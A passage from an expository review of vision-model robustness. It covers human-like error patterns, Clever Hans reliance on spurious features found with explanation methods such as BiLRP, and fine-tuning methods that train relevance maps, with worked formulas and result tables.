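| Moderate | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Under moderate distortion, vision transformers' errors were less like people's than convolutional networks' errors were, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on undistorted images. Under severe blur and noise, convolutional networks had close to zero error consistency with people. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the vision-language models also had different training data, and the researchers counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers.

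Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable and interpretable. Predictability is useful because a radiologist could learn which scans need a second look. But people and models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens with convolutional networks under moderate distortion, where texture and shape often still indicate the same answer. A network that uses texture can then agree with a person who uses shape, so it would be wrong to explain the network's answer by shape.

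## Can explanations find and correct reliance on the wrong features?

An explanation can make a model more robust if it shows a developer that the model uses the wrong feature and the developer then corrects it. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe an early case. The winning entry in an image-recognition competition recognised some horses by a copyright watermark, which was common on the dataset's horse photographs. Organisers and participants overlooked the watermarks for years, until heat maps of the model's decisions showed the problem. Clustering the maps showed that the model had four strategies for recognising horses, two of them based on the watermark. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the person asking the questions.

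Samek and Müller argue that a single test image can sometimes expose such a fault. One image was enough here because a watermark is easy to see and obviously has nothing to do with horses.

### Wrong reasons in pretrained models

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the same fault in models trained without task labels. Such a model has no class score to explain, so they explained why it gives two images similar features. Their method, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides an output among the units of the layer below according to their contributions and repeats this down to the pixels. If Φ_k(x) is feature k of image x, the similarity of two images is Σ_k Φ_k(x)·Φ_k(x′), and BiLRP divides it into

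Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′)),

where ⊗ multiplies the contribution of each region in one image by that of each region in the other. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in one X-ray, with 1.5 from a printed label and 0.5 from the lungs, and the value 1 in another, with 0.8 from the label and 0.2 from the lungs. The feature adds 2 to the similarity. The two labels account for 1.2 of this and the two pairs of lungs for only 0.1.

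Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical scans and their captions. In the example pairs of X-rays from COVID patients, the similarity came from written annotations. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's features averaged 88.6% accuracy over positive and negative scans. All the positive scans came from one online collection, and most of the negative training scans came from another. The classifier made no mistakes on test scans from the second collection, but it labelled 40% of the negative scans from the first (about 10 of 25) as COVID. This error rate alone doesn't show that the text was responsible, because any other sign of where a scan came from could have caused the same mistakes.

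Their tests on ImageNet photographs are more direct. They trained some classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and others to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, using features from CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learns by matching altered views of an image, as SimCLR does. After training, they added a logo to every truck photograph and tested the fish classifiers only on photographs that included people, with the classes rebalanced.

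| Features | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, text-sensitive channels removed | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

BiLRP had shown that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by the text of a logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck itself. Consistent with this, only CLIP lost much accuracy when every image had a logo. In the fish photographs, all three models responded to people and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this reliance on text and people to the pretraining tasks. Text and faces help CLIP match an image to its caption, and a person in the centre often remains visible in both crops that SimCLR has to match.

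The fish results are less clear than the truck results. The supervised network also lost 2 points, so the photographs with people may be harder. Only Barlow Twins lost far more, at 7.5 points.

The strongest evidence is that Kauffmann and colleagues restored almost all the accuracy lost to the logos by removing the channels that responded most to text in an early layer of CLIP. This changed the pretrained model itself, so other classifiers built on it could benefit too.

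They also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which scores a product photograph by its distance from the nearest photographs of defect-free products. Pixel maps put most of the relevance on the defect, but some on the empty background. When the researchers divided the relevance by spatial frequency as well as by position, they found that the background's share came mostly from very fine patterns. They then replaced the crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths away such patterns. Image quality improved, but the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. When they added a blur before the detector, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one.

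### Features that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) are much less optimistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artefacts to training images so that they knew which models relied on the artefacts. They tested whether attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see as separate objects, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't.

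The two studies are compatible. A logo has a definite place in the image, and anyone who sees it highlighted knows that it isn't part of the truck. The fine patterns in the product photographs are more like the blurred background. An ordinary map highlighted the wrong place but didn't show what the detector was responding to there, and the researchers found the cause only after they chose to examine frequencies. Kauffmann and colleagues also knew these models and datasets well, and they did not test whether an uninformed user would reach the same conclusions.

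A map is therefore most useful for identifying features that may be spurious, each of which the developer needs to test with an experiment like adding the logo. Once the developer has confirmed a spurious feature, it is worth collecting group labels for Group DRO or last-layer retraining. A map that highlights no suspicious features is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't rely on any.

### Training the map

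Some methods correct the model through the map itself, by adding a penalty for relevance in the wrong places. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned seven ImageNet models this way. Let R be the relevance of each part of the image, from 0 to 1, and let S be a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The loss terms are

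L_bg = mean[(R·(1 − S))²], L_fg = mean[(R·S − 1)²], L_class = −ln p_c,

where c is the class that the model already predicts and p_c its probability. Training minimises

0.8·(2·L_bg + 0.3·L_fg) + 0.2·L_class.

The first term penalises relevance in the background, the second encourages the model to use more of the object, and the third discourages it from changing its answers. The background term has more weight than the object term, so before averaging, a background patch with a relevance of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the loss, while an object patch with the same relevance adds 0.06.

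Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. The masks came from people or from an automatic method based on a self-supervised vision transformer. The baselines were GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons, two earlier methods that penalise gradients outside the mask. The table gives results for a ViT-B.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
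| None | 81.5% | 16.0% | 33.8% | 35.4% | 35.1% |
| GradMask | 81.8% | 17.5% | 34.5% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 81.9% | 18.9% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 38.1% |
| Relevance maps, human masks | 80.3% | 24.1% | 36.3% | 36.2% | 42.2% |
| Relevance maps, automatic masks | 80.4% | 23.0% | 35.4% | 35.8% | 40.8% |

Across all seven models, human masks raised accuracy by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.8 on ImageNet. Automatic masks did about as well. The gain on sketches was only 0.9 points, which makes sense if the method works by reducing reliance on the background, since many sketches have none. Removing the background term from the ViT-B's training cut its gain on ImageNet-A from 8.1 points to 3.1.

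ALIGN, which Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, introduced, learns its masks during training. A small second network, the masker, produces a mask M for each image x and is trained to minimise

(f_y(x·M) − f_y(x·(1 − M)) − 1)²,

plus penalties for large or ragged masks, where f_y is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The mask should therefore cover whatever the classifier needs. The classifier in turn minimises its ordinary loss, a penalty for differences between its Grad-CAM map and the mask, and a term based on mixup.

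This procedure can reinforce a classifier's mistake. Suppose a classifier relies on the sofa to recognise cats, and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 when only the sofa is visible and 0.2 when only the cat is visible. A mask that selects the sofa has a loss of (0.9 − 0.2 − 1)² = 0.09, while a mask that selects the cat has a loss of (0.2 − 0.9 − 1)² = 2.89. The masker will therefore select the sofa, and the classifier will then learn to highlight it.

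Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one domain at a time and tested it on the others. The baselines included SGT, SGDrop and DRE, which also use attribution maps during training but need no human masks. The table averages the published accuracies over the 12 pairs of domains in each dataset.

| Training | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.6% | 31.1% |
| SGT | 63.4% | 33.7% |
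| SGDrop | 60.5% | 34.5% |
| DRE | 64.2% | 32.7% |
| ALIGN | 65.9% | 31.8% |

ALIGN beats ordinary training by only about one percentage point on each dataset, and three other methods beat it on Terra Incognita, so Hong and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms the baselines is too strong. They also tried replacing the learned mask with the brightness of each pixel. When training and test images came from the same domain, the brightness mask did about as well as ALIGN on one of the four VLCS domains (86.90% against 86.91%) and slightly worse on the other three.

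Brightness is the standard guide in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. Their loss is

L_cls + 0.5·L_adv + L_guide + L_mix.

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss. L_adv penalises changes in both the answer and the Grad-CAM map when an adversarial attack alters the image. L_guide penalises differences between the map and a greyscale copy of the image. L_mix is again based on mixup. Chen and colleagues treat the greyscale copy as a rough guide to objects and their edges, but its values are highest where the image is bright, so for a black dog on snow it marks the snow instead of the dog.

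On the same 12 pairs of VLCS domains, their method averaged 65.9% with a ResNet-50. Ordinary training averaged 61.5%, and a baseline that penalises large input gradients without a guide averaged 63.6%. The ablation that removes L_guide doesn't report accuracy on new domains, so it doesn't show how much of the 4.4-point gain came from the guide. Ordinary training scored 3 points higher in Hong and colleagues' study, even though that study used a smaller network. Differences in training setup can therefore matter as much as the method, as DomainBed had already shown.

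A separate test that varied the quality of the guides is more informative. Its baseline scores match those for models trained on Caltech101, one of the VLCS domains, although the caption names another domain. Average accuracy on the other three domains was 36.9% with ordinary training, 38.4% with very noisy guides, 41.3% with greyscale guides and 47.5% with human-made ones. Accurate guides clearly helped, but even very noisy ones did slightly better than ordinary training, so other parts of the method probably contributed too.

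### Does a better map mean better reasons?

All three methods train the map directly, so an improved map is not independent evidence that the model's reasons have improved. Chefer and colleagues' fine-tuning raised the share of pixels on which the ViT-B's maps agreed with object outlines from 76.3% to 82.1%, but the loss rewards this kind of agreement.

A model can satisfy a penalty on gradients and still depend on the background. Let b be 1 for an indoor background and −1 for an outdoor one, and suppose the background adds 3·tanh(10b) to the score for "cat". This function is almost flat at both values, so the gradient with respect to b is close to zero on every training image, and the gradient map doesn't highlight the background. But moving the cat outdoors lowers the "cat" score by 6. Grad-CAM can also miss this dependence, because it uses a late layer, where a unit located over the cat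 may already have combined information from much of the photograph.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound that shows what else is needed. If two images differ only in their backgrounds, by a distance Δ, the model's outputs differ by at most

g·Δ + ½·κ·Δ²,

where g is the size of the background gradient at the first image and κ limits how quickly the gradient changes. A clean map makes only g small. With g = 0 and κ = 0.1, the outputs differ by at most 0.2 when Δ is 2. When Δ is 20 the limit is 20, which is useless for probabilities. Replacing a whole background is a large change, so the bound says little about the case that matters most.

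To test whether fine-tuning changed what a model relies on or only improved its explanation maps, a developer can paste the objects from test photographs onto new backgrounds and count how often the model's answers change. The comparison should include the original model, a model fine-tuned with the correct masks, and one fine-tuned in the same way with masks from other images. If training reduced reliance on the background, the model trained with the correct masks should change its answers least often. If training improved only the maps, the answers will change about as often as before. Of the results above, Chefer and colleagues' gain on ObjectNet comes closest to this test, but ObjectNet varies pose and camera angle as well as background, and the study's baselines also used correct masks.

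Ignoring the background isn't always right. Chefer and colleagues found that the effect of their training varied considerably between classes, and suggest that some classes depend more on context. Water is good evidence for a boat, but a model that relies on it may miss a boat on a trailer. In the earlier camera-trap experiments, models did better when the new backgrounds preserved each animal's habitat. Context is legitimate evidence if its relation to the label will still hold where the model is used, but an outline of the object can't show whether it will. An outline can also enclose a spurious feature. For example, if a mask covers the whole chest in an X-ray, a model could still diagnose a collapsed lung from the chest tube.
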